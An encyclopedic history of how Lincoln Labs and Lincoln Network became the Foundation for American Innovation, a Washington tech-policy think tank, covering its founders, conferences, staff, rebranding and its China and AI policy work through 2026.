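# How Lincoln Network became the Foundation for American Innovation

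## Lincoln Labs and Lincoln Network, 2013–2021

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a technology policy think tank in Washington, DC. It was called Lincoln Network for several years before it took its present name on 25 April 2023. Zach Graves and Garrett Johnson wrote in *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation* (2023) that the new name reflected the "growing scope and impact" of its work. The organisation began as Lincoln Labs, a spare-time project of young technology workers around San Francisco who wanted to find other conservatives in their industry and help the right build better software.

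### The founders and their complaint

Garrett Johnson, Aaron Ginn and Chris Abrams founded Lincoln Labs. Johnson had worked for former Florida governor Jeb Bush and Indiana senator Richard Lugar, and had co-founded SendHub, a telecommunications start-up. Ginn had spent several months on Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. In *What Exactly Is a 'Conservatarian'?*, Roller (2014) described all three as Republican operatives who had left Washington for Silicon Valley. That description suits Johnson better than Abrams, whom the group's conference website identified as a software engineer at StumbleUpon, a web company where Ginn had also worked.

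In *Conservatives and Libertarians*, a 2014 op-ed, Johnson described the founding as a reaction to Romney's defeat. He and his partners reviewed what the right had done well and badly in 2012. As technologists, they concentrated on digital campaigning, where they found their own side "behind the progressive movement at every level".

The usual example was Romney's get-out-the-vote app, Project Orca. According to Kopytoff (2014), in *Silicon Valley's conservatives try to up their game*, volunteers at polling stations were supposed to report low turnout so that campaign workers could call voters in those precincts and urge them to vote. The app kept crashing on Election Day, which Kopytoff attributed to poor design and too little testing. Ginn blamed the managers, saying that Romney had plenty of smart people but that those in charge "didn't know how to manage engineers".

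*Rise of the 'Conservatarian' Hits S.F. this Weekend* (Musiker and Emslie, 2014) quoted a different explanation from the statistician Nate Silver. He reckoned that 80 or 90 per cent of the best minds in information technology supported Democrats, so it was unsurprising that the party had better systems. Lincoln Labs' later work addressed the problem Silver described more directly than the one Ginn described. Introducing sympathetic coders to one another may well help a party that struggles to find coders, but it does little for a campaign whose managers cannot run a software project.

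The founders also thought that right-of-centre engineers were lonely. "There wasn't a meet up group. So we decided to create one," Johnson said in HuffPost's *Silicon Valley Conservatives Plan A Netroots For The Right*. In 2015 he still called the Valley "a liberal echo chamber", and the Washington Free Beacon's *Silicon Valley's Hidden Conservatarians* described a start-up founder who kept quiet about his libertarian views in case they put off investors or a future buyer. Many in this circle were thinking of Brendan Eich, who stepped down as chief executive of Mozilla in 2014 after a backlash over his donation to the campaign against same-sex marriage in California.

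Sources differ by a year on the founding date. *Republican Reboot*, a 2014 article by Ginn, Abrams and Johnson, puts it in 2013, and the press followed them. Foundation for American Innovation's *About* page gives 2014. The most likely explanation is that the founders began holding events in 2013 and incorporated the year after. Johnson called the first efforts "really informal", and Lincoln Network's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 lists 2014 as the year of formation and Delaware as the legal domicile. Johnson has used both dates. The 2023 announcement, which he signed, says the group began in 2014, but Lincoln Network's *A Letter from Lincoln's Founders Announcing the New Leadership Team* (2021), which he also signed, counts eight years of work by December 2021.

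### Hackathons and the first Reboot

The founders' stated mission was to support a community of people who wanted to "advance liberty in the public square with the use of technology". Lincoln Labs pursued this through hackathons, where teams of programmers build a working prototype within a day or two. In 2013 it held them in San Francisco, Miami and Chicago, and at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, on subjects including online voting, city planning and language learning in schools. By mid-2014 the founders also had what they described as a national database of over 3,000 "conservatarian" technologists.

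Lincoln Labs called the audience it hoped to reach "conservatarian", a blend of "conservative" and "libertarian", but never defined the word closely. When Roller asked what it meant, Johnson replied that working out the tenets of conservatarianism was not his full-time focus and that he preferred to talk about action and results. David Boaz, executive vice president of the libertarian Cato Institute, told Roller he had never heard the term. The vagueness was useful because evangelical and libertarian engineers might disagree on social issues. According to Kopytoff, the group mostly avoided those issues, pushed fiscal conservatism and small government, and worried about surveillance by the National Security Agency.

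The first Reboot, the group's main conference, ran from 18 to 20 July 2014 at a San Francisco hotel. Kopytoff counted around 200 attendees, many of them panellists, sponsors and journalists, plus about 60 more in the hackathon. Ginn thought getting a couple of hundred conservatives into one room in San Francisco was a victory in itself: "No one thought these people existed." Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, then a likely presidential candidate, was the main draw. He argued for scrapping the rules that kept out ride-hailing services such as Uber and for teaching public school students through Khan Academy's online courses.

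Eleven teams had 24 hours to write software for problems in government and politics. Reports of the $10,000 prize differ. Kopytoff and, before the event, Johnson described it as a first prize, but Mission Local (2014) reported afterwards that the top three teams split it. Those teams had built mobile polling software, an app to block internet tracking and a service for deploying police more effectively. TheBlaze's *Silicon Valley Can Be the Cradle of Libertarian Tech*, an admiring column by the political consultant Reed Galen, lists a government transparency platform instead of the anti-tracking app.

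The conference also led to the first hard questions about the group's funding. Most of it came from Generation Opportunity, a group aimed at young voters, which got much of its own money from Freedom Partners, an organisation with ties to the industrialists Charles and David Koch. Ames (2014), in *Homophobia, racism and the Kochs*, attacked Reboot as an attempt to sell Koch libertarianism to Silicon Valley and asked why the organisers had given a keynote to Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican congresswoman who had co-sponsored a constitutional amendment against gay marriage. Ames overstated the Koch sponsorship, since Google and Microsoft were also sponsors. The question about McMorris Rodgers was harder to dismiss. Neel Kashkari, the Republican candidate for governor of California, was at the conference and more or less conceded the point, saying that for much of the technology world "the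 social issues are disqualifying". Kopytoff noted that when the subject came up on stage, nobody had a clear answer.

### From Lincoln Labs to Lincoln Network

In September 2016 The Christian Science Monitor's *A conservative in Silicon Valley* identified Ginn as founder of "Lincoln Initiative", and Microsoft's blog post *Reboot Conference* used the same name for the conference's hosts. By 2017 the group was called Lincoln Network. It had hired its first full-time employees in 2016, according to The Washington Times (2020), and had started Deployed, a programme that let conservative organisations book the spare hours of sympathetic coders. Washington Examiner's *How Conservatives Survive in Silicon Valley* compared the programme to Uber. For example, a Google engineer who would never take a job at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, could work for the think tank in the evenings.

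Lincoln also tried to measure the isolation its founders had talked about. After a pilot survey of about 400 people in Silicon Valley, it questioned nearly 2,000 technology workers across the country in October and November 2018. Nearly half thought their employer promoted a political agenda. Within that group, 63 per cent said that disagreeing with a colleague often led to ridicule, compared with one in five at companies without an agenda. Lincoln Network's *Viewpoint Inclusion in the Tech Industry* (2019) presents this as confirmation of "a shocking level of viewpoint intolerance". But among workers who saw an agenda, 47.7 per cent called it liberal and 37.9 per cent called it conservative, a much narrower gap than talk of an echo chamber would suggest.

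### A policy team in Washington

Lincoln published occasional research in its early years but had no policy staff until July 2018, when it hired Zach Graves as its first head of policy. Graves came from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, where he had founded and directed the technology and innovation programme. Earlier he had worked at Cato and at the America's Future Foundation. He lived in Washington, so Lincoln had a presence there from then on, though his 2019 speaker biography, Sched's *Zach Graves*, still described it as "headquartered in Silicon Valley".

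The next hires followed the same pattern. In March 2019 Lincoln hired Ryan Radia, a lawyer from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, to lead work on privacy, competition and internet freedom, and William Upton to run outreach and communications. Lincoln Network (2019) announced that both would work from Washington. In October it hired Dan Lips, a former Senate homeland security staffer and FBI analyst, as director of cyber and national security policy, also in Washington. By the time Lincoln Network published its accounts for 2020, the policy team had seven members, who worked on subjects including education technology, cyber security and China's influence in the technology sector.

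The conferences changed with the staff. Reboot 2018, held in San Francisco that September, drew over 200 people. Its theme was "innovation under threat". Lincoln Network's *Reboot 2018* agenda lists sessions on competition policy, data privacy law, social media and democracy, and whether activism by technology workers would cut the government off from Silicon Valley. Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser in the Trump White House, was among the speakers. In 2019 Lincoln moved the event to Washington and called it "Reboot American Innovation". The organisation added "American Innovation" to its own name more than three years later. Lincoln Network's *Reboot 2019* agenda covers competition with China, getting inventions from the laboratory to the battlefield, and the design of regulatory agencies. Neither agenda includes the hackathon around which the founders had built the first Reboot.

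#### Technical expertise in Congress

Graves's main cause was Congress's lack of scientific and technical advice, and Lincoln took over a campaign that was already under way when he joined. He had co-written a paper on the subject for R Street in January 2018 and testified to a House appropriations subcommittee that April. R Street published *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (Graves 2018) two months after Lincoln hired him.

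The campaign concerned the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that had advised Congress on science and technology until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The law that created it remained in force, so reviving it required only funding, which members of both parties had tried and failed several times to restore. In an interview with Harsha in *Convincing Congress to Remove its Tech Policy Blinders*, Graves described the closure as part of a longer decline, in which the agencies that support Congress had lost about 40 per cent of their staff since 1989 and the committees about 38 per cent. He was fairly forgiving of legislators' gaffes in hearings, arguing that they should not be expected to be experts on quantum computing but needed staff who were.

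The alternative to reviving OTA was to build up the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO had run a small technology assessment programme since a $500,000 pilot in the early 2000s. In 2019, after a spending bill called for the programme's expansion, GAO turned it into a full team for science, technology assessment and analytics. Graves (2019), testifying to the same subcommittee, declined to choose between the two options. He argued that OTA faced mainly political obstacles and GAO mainly institutional ones. GAO was used to auditing what agencies had already done with their money, and might be bad at technology assessment, which requires looking ahead. He conceded that up to 2018 GAO's programme had fallen short of OTA "based on nearly any metric", but thought the comparison unfair because the programme had a fraction of OTA's budget. He recommended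 an outside advisory council, reports that set out the trade-offs between policy options, and more use of temporary specialists.

A year later, the GAO team had grown to over 80 staff. In *S&T Capacity at the Government Accountability Office*, Graves (2020) asked GAO to examine how ordinary members of Congress might request technology assessments, because OTA had mostly served committee leaders. He thought this had left OTA with few defenders when its opponents attacked it. He also suggested giving the GAO team more autonomy, perhaps through its own budget line.

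In a joint letter from R Street and Lincoln, Mills and Graves (2019) made the conservative argument for why a small-government organisation should want Congress to hire more people. Conservatives want to limit what Congress delegates to executive agencies, but a legislature that cannot follow technical questions has little choice except to delegate them. Better advice would let Congress oversee the agencies and take back decisions. The argument is persuasive, but it depends on members using the advice, and Graves told Harsha that Congress would need broader reforms before it could make proper use of the expertise.

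Lincoln also found allies for the cause well outside the right. Graves wrote *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2020) with Daniel Schuman, policy director of the progressive group Demand Progress, and co-organised Future Congress, a coalition of over 40 organisations. In July 2019 Lincoln put out a call for papers on science advice for Congress. ITIF's *A Fresh Start for OTA* (2020) records that one of the first replies came from Rob Atkinson, who had worked at OTA and proposed a design for a new office.

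#### Money and new subjects

Lincoln's funding had broadened by then. Lincoln Network's *Lincoln's 2018 funding breakdown and commitment to independence* (2019) put the annual budget at $2.4 million, with no funder providing more than a tenth of it. The Charles Koch Foundation was still a major supporter, but so was the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, which is not usually considered a Koch ally. Foundations gave 75 per cent of the money in 2018 and corporations 9 per cent. Lincoln said it deliberately favoured foundations and individuals over companies, and expected a similar mix in 2019. The corporate share was 27 per cent in 2020, on a budget of $2.7 million.

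In 2021 Lincoln expanded its policy work with a programme on technology, criminal justice and civil liberties, led by Arthur Rizer, another recruit from R Street. The programme was set up to study the risks of biometrics and electronic surveillance as well as the benefits of new tools. According to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, Lincoln also joined a bipartisan coalition asking Congress to give the Federal Trade Commission more money to hire engineers, technologists and economists. This support for a larger regulator contrasted with Rand Paul's remark at the first Reboot, seven years earlier, that "you want to minimize" government.

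## New leadership and a new name, 2022–2023

Garrett Johnson and Aaron Ginn stopped running Lincoln Network day to day at the end of 2021. In a letter that Lincoln Network published on 12 December, Johnson wrote that they were starting a venture-backed technology company and would stay on the board, with Johnson as chairman. Zach Graves, the head of policy, became executive director, and Grace Meyer, the head of development, became chief operating officer. The founders' new company was Hydra Host. Early in 2023, Campaigns & Elections reported in *Lincoln Network Gears Up for Tech Policy Fights* that it kept them "mostly occupied".

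Johnson called Graves a "veteran Washington policy researcher" and expected him to keep connecting Silicon Valley with Washington. He named some issues that made the work urgent. One was individual liberty "in the new digital public square", meaning free speech on social media. Another was the promise of Web3, a loose term for internet services that run on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. He also wanted the United States to lead the resistance to "technology-enabled totalitarianism", above all China's.

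Dan Lips, hired in 2019, took over Graves's old job. By 5 April 2022 he was head of policy, and he signed Lincoln Network's *Lincoln Policy Quarterly Activities Update, Q1 2022* (2022) under that title. Its first item was a new rule about who spoke for Lincoln.

### The open voice policy

Graves (2022) announced the rule in *Lincoln's Voice* on 23 March. When he started the policy team in 2018, it was "a team of one", and there was little point in separating his opinions from the organisation's. Four years later, the team was large enough for its members to disagree with one another, and he wanted them to be free to do so in public.

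The open voice policy allowed mid-level and senior experts on staff to hold their own views, endorse positions and openly contradict their colleagues, as long as their views fell within the scope of Lincoln's "work, values, and mission". Lincoln also stopped signing coalition letters and issue platforms without a named staff member as co-signer, except in "a few special cases and legacy projects".

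Graves disliked two common arrangements at think tanks. Some have a "one voice" policy, in which the leadership decides what the organisation believes, and he thought this restricted intellectual freedom and hurt morale. Others try to avoid taking positions at all, which he considered impractical for a group that wanted to change policy. He also expected the open rule to help Lincoln attract and keep good people.

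A Lincoln fellow could argue for or against a particular antitrust bill, but the policy did not protect one who rejected the mission itself, and Graves did not say who would decide what counted as rejecting it. The organisation also continued to speak of itself as "we". In its update for the third quarter of 2022, Lincoln Network told supporters that its experts had criticised many "onerous Democrat-led bills" aimed at large technology companies, and that "we have supported" more money for the agencies enforcing existing competition law. That is close to an institutional position, even if individuals had written the articles and testimony behind it.

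Still, the rule allowed differences of emphasis. In late 2022 Lincoln Network listed both Ryan Khurana's "The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI" and Deepesh Chaudhari's "Congress Needs Foresight on Future AI Risks" among its publications, though an organisation with a single position on AI would probably have had to choose between them.

### Lincoln on the eve of the change

The policy team grew quickly under Graves and Lips. Recruits in 2022 included Geoffrey Cain, a foreign correspondent who had written a book on Chinese surveillance, and Evan Swarztrauber, a former adviser at the Federal Communications Commission. Jon Askonas, a politics professor at the Catholic University of America, became a nonresident senior fellow. Samuel Hammond, an economist who had directed social policy at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, joined in early 2023.

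Much of their work concerned China. Lars Erik Schönander, a technologist on the team, studied Chinese purchases of American farmland and argued that the government collected poor data on them. He also wanted federal agencies to stop buying drones from DJI, a Chinese manufacturer. Cain testified about TikTok at a Senate hearing where the other witnesses were executives from TikTok, Meta, Twitter and YouTube. At the end of 2022 Congress banned TikTok from government devices, and Lincoln listed the ban among the policies its scholars had supported. Many other people had supported it too, and most states had passed similar bans by the following spring, so it is hard to give Lincoln much of the credit.

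Its claim is stronger on government audits. Lips had spent several years urging Congress to ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO) how much money the government would save by acting on the office's outstanding recommendations. Congress asked for the figure in December 2022. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Activities Update, Q2 2023* (2023) reported in July 2023 that GAO had estimated the savings at between $92 billion and $182 billion.

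The team also kept up Graves's interest in how Congress works. In November 2022 it published proposals for the rules of the incoming House of Representatives. Lincoln Network reported that the new Republican majority adopted some of them, including a requirement that committees plan what to do about programmes that still receive money after their legal authorisation has expired. Congress had spent $461 billion on such programmes the year before.

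#### What Studio built

In its tax return for 2022, Lincoln Network reported spending $1,031,335 on Studio, its in-house product team, and $365,036 on events. It described Studio as "the liberty skunkworks", after the term for a small unit that develops experimental products away from a company's main business. The founders had wanted the political right to write better software, and Studio still pursued that goal.

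Studio's main product was Schoolahoop, a website where parents could find and compare local schools. It served the school choice movement, which wants public money or scholarships to help families pick a school other than the one their district assigns. In mid-2022 Lincoln Network reported that Schoolahoop had expanded from Texas and Florida into Arizona and the Kansas City area. It launched across Wisconsin in January 2023. Studio also built a version that other groups could place on their own websites, and School Choice Wisconsin was using it by the end of 2022. Lincoln reported that traffic rose 308 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 but did not give visitor numbers, so the increase could have been from a very small base.

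Project Nickel published how much public schools spent per pupil. By mid-2022 it covered all 50 states and the District of Columbia, up from 37 states, using data from Edunomics Lab and funding from EdChoice, a group that promotes school choice. Studio planned to add a comparison of spending and results, but in July 2023 it was still looking for a funder for the feature.

BIPbounty collected tax-deductible donations to reward people who found flaws in a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal, or BIP, which anyone can write to suggest a change to Bitcoin's software. Its first subject was BIP-119, by Jeremy Rubin. Donors had publicly committed more than 5.5 bitcoins by mid-2022, but the project had received only about 1.3 by that autumn, and the total had barely changed by July 2023. In the spring of 2023, Studio was still working towards its first award.

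#### Events, fellows and podcasts

Lincoln continued to introduce people to one another through its Policy Hackers fellowship, a year-long course that taught technology workers how policy is made while they kept their jobs. The third group met in Miami in October 2022 and in Washington in March 2023. The Washington meeting included sessions with Senate staff, dinner with a member of the Federal Communications Commission and bowling at the White House.

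The Miami meeting coincided with Reboot 2022, which drew roughly 200 people, about as many as the first Reboot eight years earlier. The speakers included Miami mayor Francis Suarez, investor David Sacks and writer Cory Doctorow. Lincoln was pleased with Politico's account of the day, which called its style "'builder' politics" and described it as close to "a new kind of American politics".

Lincoln also sponsored *The Realignment*, a podcast on which Marshall Kosloff and Saagar Enjeti discussed changes in American politics, and had recently started its own podcast, *The Dynamist*, hosted by Swarztrauber. On 25 January 2023 about 150 policymakers and policy writers attended Realignment Live, a Washington conference based on *The Realignment*. The programme gave the subject as "the future of conservatism" and listed Johnson to give the welcome and the president of the Heritage Foundation among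 the speakers. Politico's write-up, as quoted by Lincoln, called the organisation one of the "Washington policy outfits most laser-focused on the intersection" of future technology and political ideology.

Several months before the organisation dropped "Network" from its name, other journalists were also calling it a think tank. Kaminer (2022), covering Reboot for a Miami news site in *What are the public policy impacts of the latest tech?*, introduced Lincoln as "a technology-focused policy think tank". Campaigns & Elections, a trade publication, called it a "boutique think tank" that was hiring for the coming fights over digital privacy, cryptocurrency and online speech.

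### The announcement of April 2023

On 25 April 2023 Graves and Johnson explained each word of the new name. "Foundation" replaced "Network" because the organisation had outgrown its original purpose of hosting events for Washington and Silicon Valley. They wrote that, with a research team and a product team, it had become "a central hub, or Foundation" in a movement to make technology serve the American republic. The word "foundation" can mislead, because many American foundations exist to give money away, whereas this one depends on grants from others.

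They chose "American" in response to "rising digital authoritarianism abroad" and pessimism at home about technology and the country itself. They contrasted both with an American "spirit of optimism" and added that the best technologies and companies had started in American cities. That claim was more rhetoric than argument, since the World Wide Web was invented at a laboratory near Geneva, but the word suited a policy team that had spent the previous year on TikTok, Chinese drones and farmland.

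Graves and Johnson gave their broadest justification for "Innovation". They credited innovation with lifting millions of people out of poverty and called for more experimentation and a readiness to challenge "stagnant industries and old orthodoxies". They applied the word to policy and governance as well as technology. Under a narrower definition, Graves's long campaign to improve Congress's staff and procedures would fit the new name rather awkwardly.

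A day earlier, Graves had given almost the same explanation in his letter for *FAI's 2022 Annual Report* (2023), but he was more careful there about the organisation's past. He wrote that events were "still a core part of what we do" but "no longer our sole focus", and that the organisation was "not just a network", where the announcement left out "just". He also explained the word "American", saying that many of the issues his staff studied had a global reach but that their basic emphasis was on the United States.

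The two texts also differ on timing. In the annual report, Graves described the change as "effective Q1 2023", meaning by 31 March, but the April announcement begins with "Today". Lincoln was still using its old name in public at the end of the first quarter. In the quarterly update that covered its March events, Graves signed as executive director of Lincoln Network. Most likely the board or the lawyers completed the change in the first quarter and the staff waited until April to announce it, though neither letter explains the gap.

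#### Stated reasons and inferred ones

In the letters, Graves and Johnson said they wanted a name that explained the mission better to "technologists, policymakers, founders, and politicos". They thought the organisation's influence and ambitions had grown, and they no longer saw it mainly as a host of events. Its 2022 spending supports the last point, since Studio alone cost nearly three times as much as events.

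Neither letter gives a move to Washington as a reason for the new name, and the dates do not suggest a sudden relocation in 2023. Lincoln had employed policy staff in Washington since 2018, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Past Events* lists an office-warming party there on 13 May 2022, almost a year before the announcement. The growth of the Washington policy team certainly helped to make "Network" a poor description, but that is only an indirect reason for the new name.

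The AI boom probably did not prompt the new name, although the change came five months after the release of ChatGPT and the Foundation for American Innovation's *About Us* page now lists artificial intelligence and energy among its main fields. Graves and Johnson mentioned neither field. They promised that the research team would continue to study government modernisation, research and development in "breakthrough technologies", and strategic competition between the United States and China, and that the product team would keep working on "education and beyond". AI could count as a breakthrough technology, and several members of staff were already writing about it, but an organisation renaming itself for the AI boom would surely have mentioned AI by name.

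The list also shows how far the priorities had shifted in 16 months. Of the problems Johnson had named when stepping down, only competition with China remained. Online speech and Web3 were gone. Web3 had had a bad year, and after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, Luke Hogg, Lincoln's director of outreach, published an article titled "Don't Let FTX's Fall Discredit Blockchain".

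The new name does not look like a break with the founders either, since Johnson signed the announcement as co-founder and chairman. Graves's interests had also been moving toward the name's themes for some time. In The Dynamist's *Make America Dynamist Again w/ Zach Graves* (2022), he and Swarztrauber discussed whether the country had lost its capacity for major technological advances and what China's rise meant for the traditional case for free markets. Both subjects reappear in the announcement's remarks on "American" and "Innovation".

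#### The same mission

Graves and Johnson said that "our mission continues" and defined it as developing "technology, talent, and ideas that support a better, freer, and more abundant future". Invitations to the launch party repeated this definition and added a phrase adapted from the preamble to the US Constitution, "a more perfect union between technology and the American republic". The phrase was older than the new name. The Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation*, a page on a grant awarded in March 2022, used it to describe Lincoln Network.

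The wording of the mission had never been entirely fixed, however. That September, the Hewlett Foundation described Lincoln's mission for another grant as bringing together leaders from government and technology "to converse, collaborate, and affect change". That is a network's mission, whereas the 2023 statement starts with things the organisation would produce. In that sense the announcement did change the mission statement, even if the staff carried on with the same projects.

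Two older names remained in use inside the organisation. Studio became Labs, a name that recalled the Lincoln Labs of 2013 but referred to something different. "Network" became the name of the events team, as Graves explained a year later in *FAI's 2023 Annual Report* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024).

### The launch party and the new board

The Foundation for American Innovation celebrated its rebranding on 17 May 2023 with a happy hour at Tiki TNT, a bar and distillery on the Washington waterfront. It invited guests to meet the "newly rebranded" organisation and told them its politics was one of "builders, hackers, and founders", close to the label Politico had given it in Miami. In the small print, it assured them that the party complied with House, Senate and executive branch ethics rules as a "widely attended event", a category that allows officials and congressional staff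 to accept free admission.

The board also changed. In April 2022, four months after the founders stepped back, Lincoln added Michael Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, and Laurent Crenshaw, head of global policy at Patreon, a website where audiences pay writers and artists. FAI appointed three more members in May 2023. Kmele Foster was a partner at the media company Freethink/Big Think, and Tamara Winter was commissioning editor of Stripe Press, the publishing arm of the payments company Stripe. The third, Michael Kratsios, had spoken at Reboot 2018 and since served as chief technology officer of the United States.

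## Work on AI, energy and national security, 2023–2026

When Lincoln Network became the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), it had an established programme on China, an economist who had recently started writing about AI, and very little on energy. FAI built up its AI and energy programmes over the next three years. Its quarterly updates list laws and executive orders that resemble its scholars' proposals, but often without evidence that FAI influenced them. In mid-2026, for instance, FAI described several government decisions as "in line with" its recommendations, which could be true even if the officials responsible had never read anything it published.

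### China and national security

Lars Erik Schönander supplied many of the figures behind FAI's warnings about China. In 2023 he produced what FAI called the first estimate of drone spending by state agencies other than the police. Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Activities Update, Q3 2023* (2023) reports that, on average, 85 per cent of the drones these agencies bought from 2010 to 2022 were Chinese, and that the average state spent 76 per cent of its drone money on them. The lower share of spending suggests that Chinese drones were cheaper, which would explain why agencies kept buying them. Schönander also surveyed major container ports and found that 49 per cent of the average port's ship-to-shore cranes came from one Chinese company, ZPMC. He warned that hackers could use the cranes to spy on ports or disrupt them.

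In April 2023 Schönander asked a House appropriations subcommittee to stop the Department of Homeland Security and its partners from buying Chinese drones with department money. The full committee approved a bill with such a ban two months later, the Foundation for American Innovation told supporters that July. The timing suggests his request may have influenced the committee, but others had also raised concerns about Chinese drones. According to Lincoln Network, the governor of Texas had already banned the state government from using DJI drones, and senators from both parties had asked for a federal study of the risks.

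On farmland, Schönander and Geoffrey Cain worried most about Chinese purchases near military bases. A 1978 law requires the Department of Agriculture to collect data on foreign owners, and Schönander wanted the department to enforce the law properly and publish the data. The department made its database public in 2023 and announced an online filing system in 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that The New York Times cited its work when reporting on the 2025 changes. The citation is good evidence that journalists regarded Schönander as an authority, but weaker evidence that the department did.

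Graves and Dan Lips recommended in 2022 that Congress force TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app. The House passed such a bill in early 2024, and the Foundation for American Innovation reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee had quoted Graves in its press release. A supportive quotation does not show that he shaped the bill.

Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires universities to disclose payments from foreign sources. In 2022, Lincoln's product team built a dashboard to show the Department of Education how it might publish these disclosures. When the department announced a new portal in late 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) wrote that it "mirrors" the dashboard. The comparison is loose, because by FAI's own description the portal was for filing disclosures of $250,000 or more a year, while the dashboard displayed disclosures universities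 had already made.

FAI's work on China also led it to criticise American companies. In 2025 Luke Hogg published scorecards on 11 of them, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and argued that their conduct in China had repeatedly clashed with American interests and values.

### Hammond's case for regulating the most powerful AI

Samuel Hammond started FAI's sustained work on AI. In the spring of 2023 Elon Musk and other technologists called for a six-month pause in training large models, and some researchers warned that AI might eventually wipe out humanity. Hammond and Jon Askonas replied that summer with "Common Sense on AI", an essay in the policy journal *American Affairs*. They took the danger seriously but thought that some of the proposed remedies might be worse.

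Hammond and Askonas first argued that the case for a pause rests on disasters that are very unlikely but very harmful, so it depends heavily on their estimated probability. Lowering the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 cuts the expected loss tenfold. They gave two reasons for a lower estimate. A hostile AI would have trouble acting in a physical world where many critical systems are still manual, and language models seemed to absorb ordinary human assumptions as they improved. They expected that a model told to make paperclips more efficiently would interpret the instruction as ruling out killing anyone. A reader who finds these reasons unconvincing could use the same calculation to justify much stricter rules.

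Hammond and Askonas also feared what a worldwide pause would require. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI safety researcher, had proposed that governments be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. They thought a global authoritarian government was a more plausible disaster than a world-ending AI.

Their alternative distinguished "vertical" progress, which means building bigger and stronger models, from "horizontal" progress, which means putting existing models to work across the economy. They wanted regulators to leave horizontal progress mostly alone, since it offered large benefits at fairly low risk. For vertical progress, they suggested that companies declare large training runs and obtain approval before starting them. They also proposed a government supercomputing cluster where researchers could study how large models work, and regulation to keep powerful models from becoming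 open source. The approval requirement was effectively a form of licensing, and it was considerably stricter than what FAI later praised.

Hammond applied the same distinction in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that had asked how to hold AI systems accountable. In *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, Hammond (2023) objected that the agency's definition of an AI system could cover almost any automated process. He proposed a threshold based on the computing cost of matching GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Companies able to exceed it would have to disclose their plans and submit to outside audits of their security and their models' alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour fits their developers' intentions.

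Hammond thought this would be practical because only a handful of companies could afford such training. He argued that tight rules on existing products might push investors towards building more powerful models and leave less time to prepare for them. He conceded that falling training costs would eventually make computing power a poor guide to what a model could do, but still thought the threshold was worth having because he expected the next five years to be decisive.

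In House testimony that December, Hammond (2023) supported a Biden administration order that set thresholds of this kind. The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained on biological sequence data. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defence. Hammond called this use of the act "controversial, but warranted" where models posed real risks to national security.

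### The AI programme in 2025 and 2026

FAI also began training people to work on AI policy. In an early 2025 update, it announced the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship and welcomed the confirmation of Michael Kratsios, a former board member, as the White House's science adviser. The fellowship was a part-time course that taught conservative policy professionals in Washington about subjects such as computing power, energy and national security. The first group had 20 people, according to FAI's *Quarterly Update, Q2 2025* (2025), and FAI reported that two of them soon took AI jobs at the White House. They were already policy professionals, so the course may not have been why they got the jobs. Two more groups of 20 followed, and FAI lengthened the course from six weeks to eight.

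By mid-2026 the AI team was also working on robotics, government surveillance and nuclear deterrence, according to Drayson's *Updates from the AI Team*. The team's best-known member, Dean Ball, had joined FAI as a senior fellow in 2025 after working on AI policy in the White House and was leaving for OpenAI.

#### Voluntary testing

In spring 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, withheld its new model Mythos from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Trump administration then considered a review system for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the president probably had no power to make such a review compulsory. In their reading, the Defense Production Act lets him prioritise defence contracts, support the production of critical goods and gather information about industry,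 but it does not clearly let him force a company to hand over a model for testing. Hammond had been much more comfortable with the Act in 2023.

Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary test instead. Companies would give new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found a serious threat, it would alert the federal cybersecurity agency, which could use an existing emergency fund to help vulnerable organisations protect themselves. Ball and Frazier admitted that the plan depended on companies agreeing to take part, but expected them to do so, partly to avoid blame for a cyberattack and partly to prevent a mandatory system. That reasoning is persuasive for a company with a reputation to protect, but much less so for a developer that does not mind being blamed.

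Later in May, about three hours before the ceremony, the White House cancelled the signing of an executive order containing a voluntary scheme. It released a revised order on 2 June. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* confirms that the final text, like the draft, ruled out mandatory licensing. FAI told supporters that the order "reflects the case Dean has made".

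Outside evidence shows that the draft order resembled Ball and Frazier's proposal, but not that the proposal influenced it. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) described the draft as "similar" to what Frazier had proposed with Ball, and pointed out that the Commerce Department had already signed testing agreements with AI companies. Ball and Frazier had also been responding to press reports of a government plan. According to FAI, the early-access period was cut from 90 days in the draft to a maximum of 30 in the final order, which was closer to what Ball and Frazier wanted. But David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had complained to Trump that the scheme could slow American companies down, and his complaint explains the change at least as well.

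Ball soon argued that the order had turned into an involuntary approval system in which nobody knew what a company had to do to get a model cleared, according to a summary in SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. In August the Center for American Progress (2026), a progressive think tank, wrote that the administration had reportedly completed the framework but declined to publish it. Ball wanted government-certified auditors to check each company against its own published safety framework. This was fairly similar to the outside audits Hammond had recommended to NTIA, though Hammond's would have applied only above a computing threshold.

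#### Anthropic, legal defence and DNA

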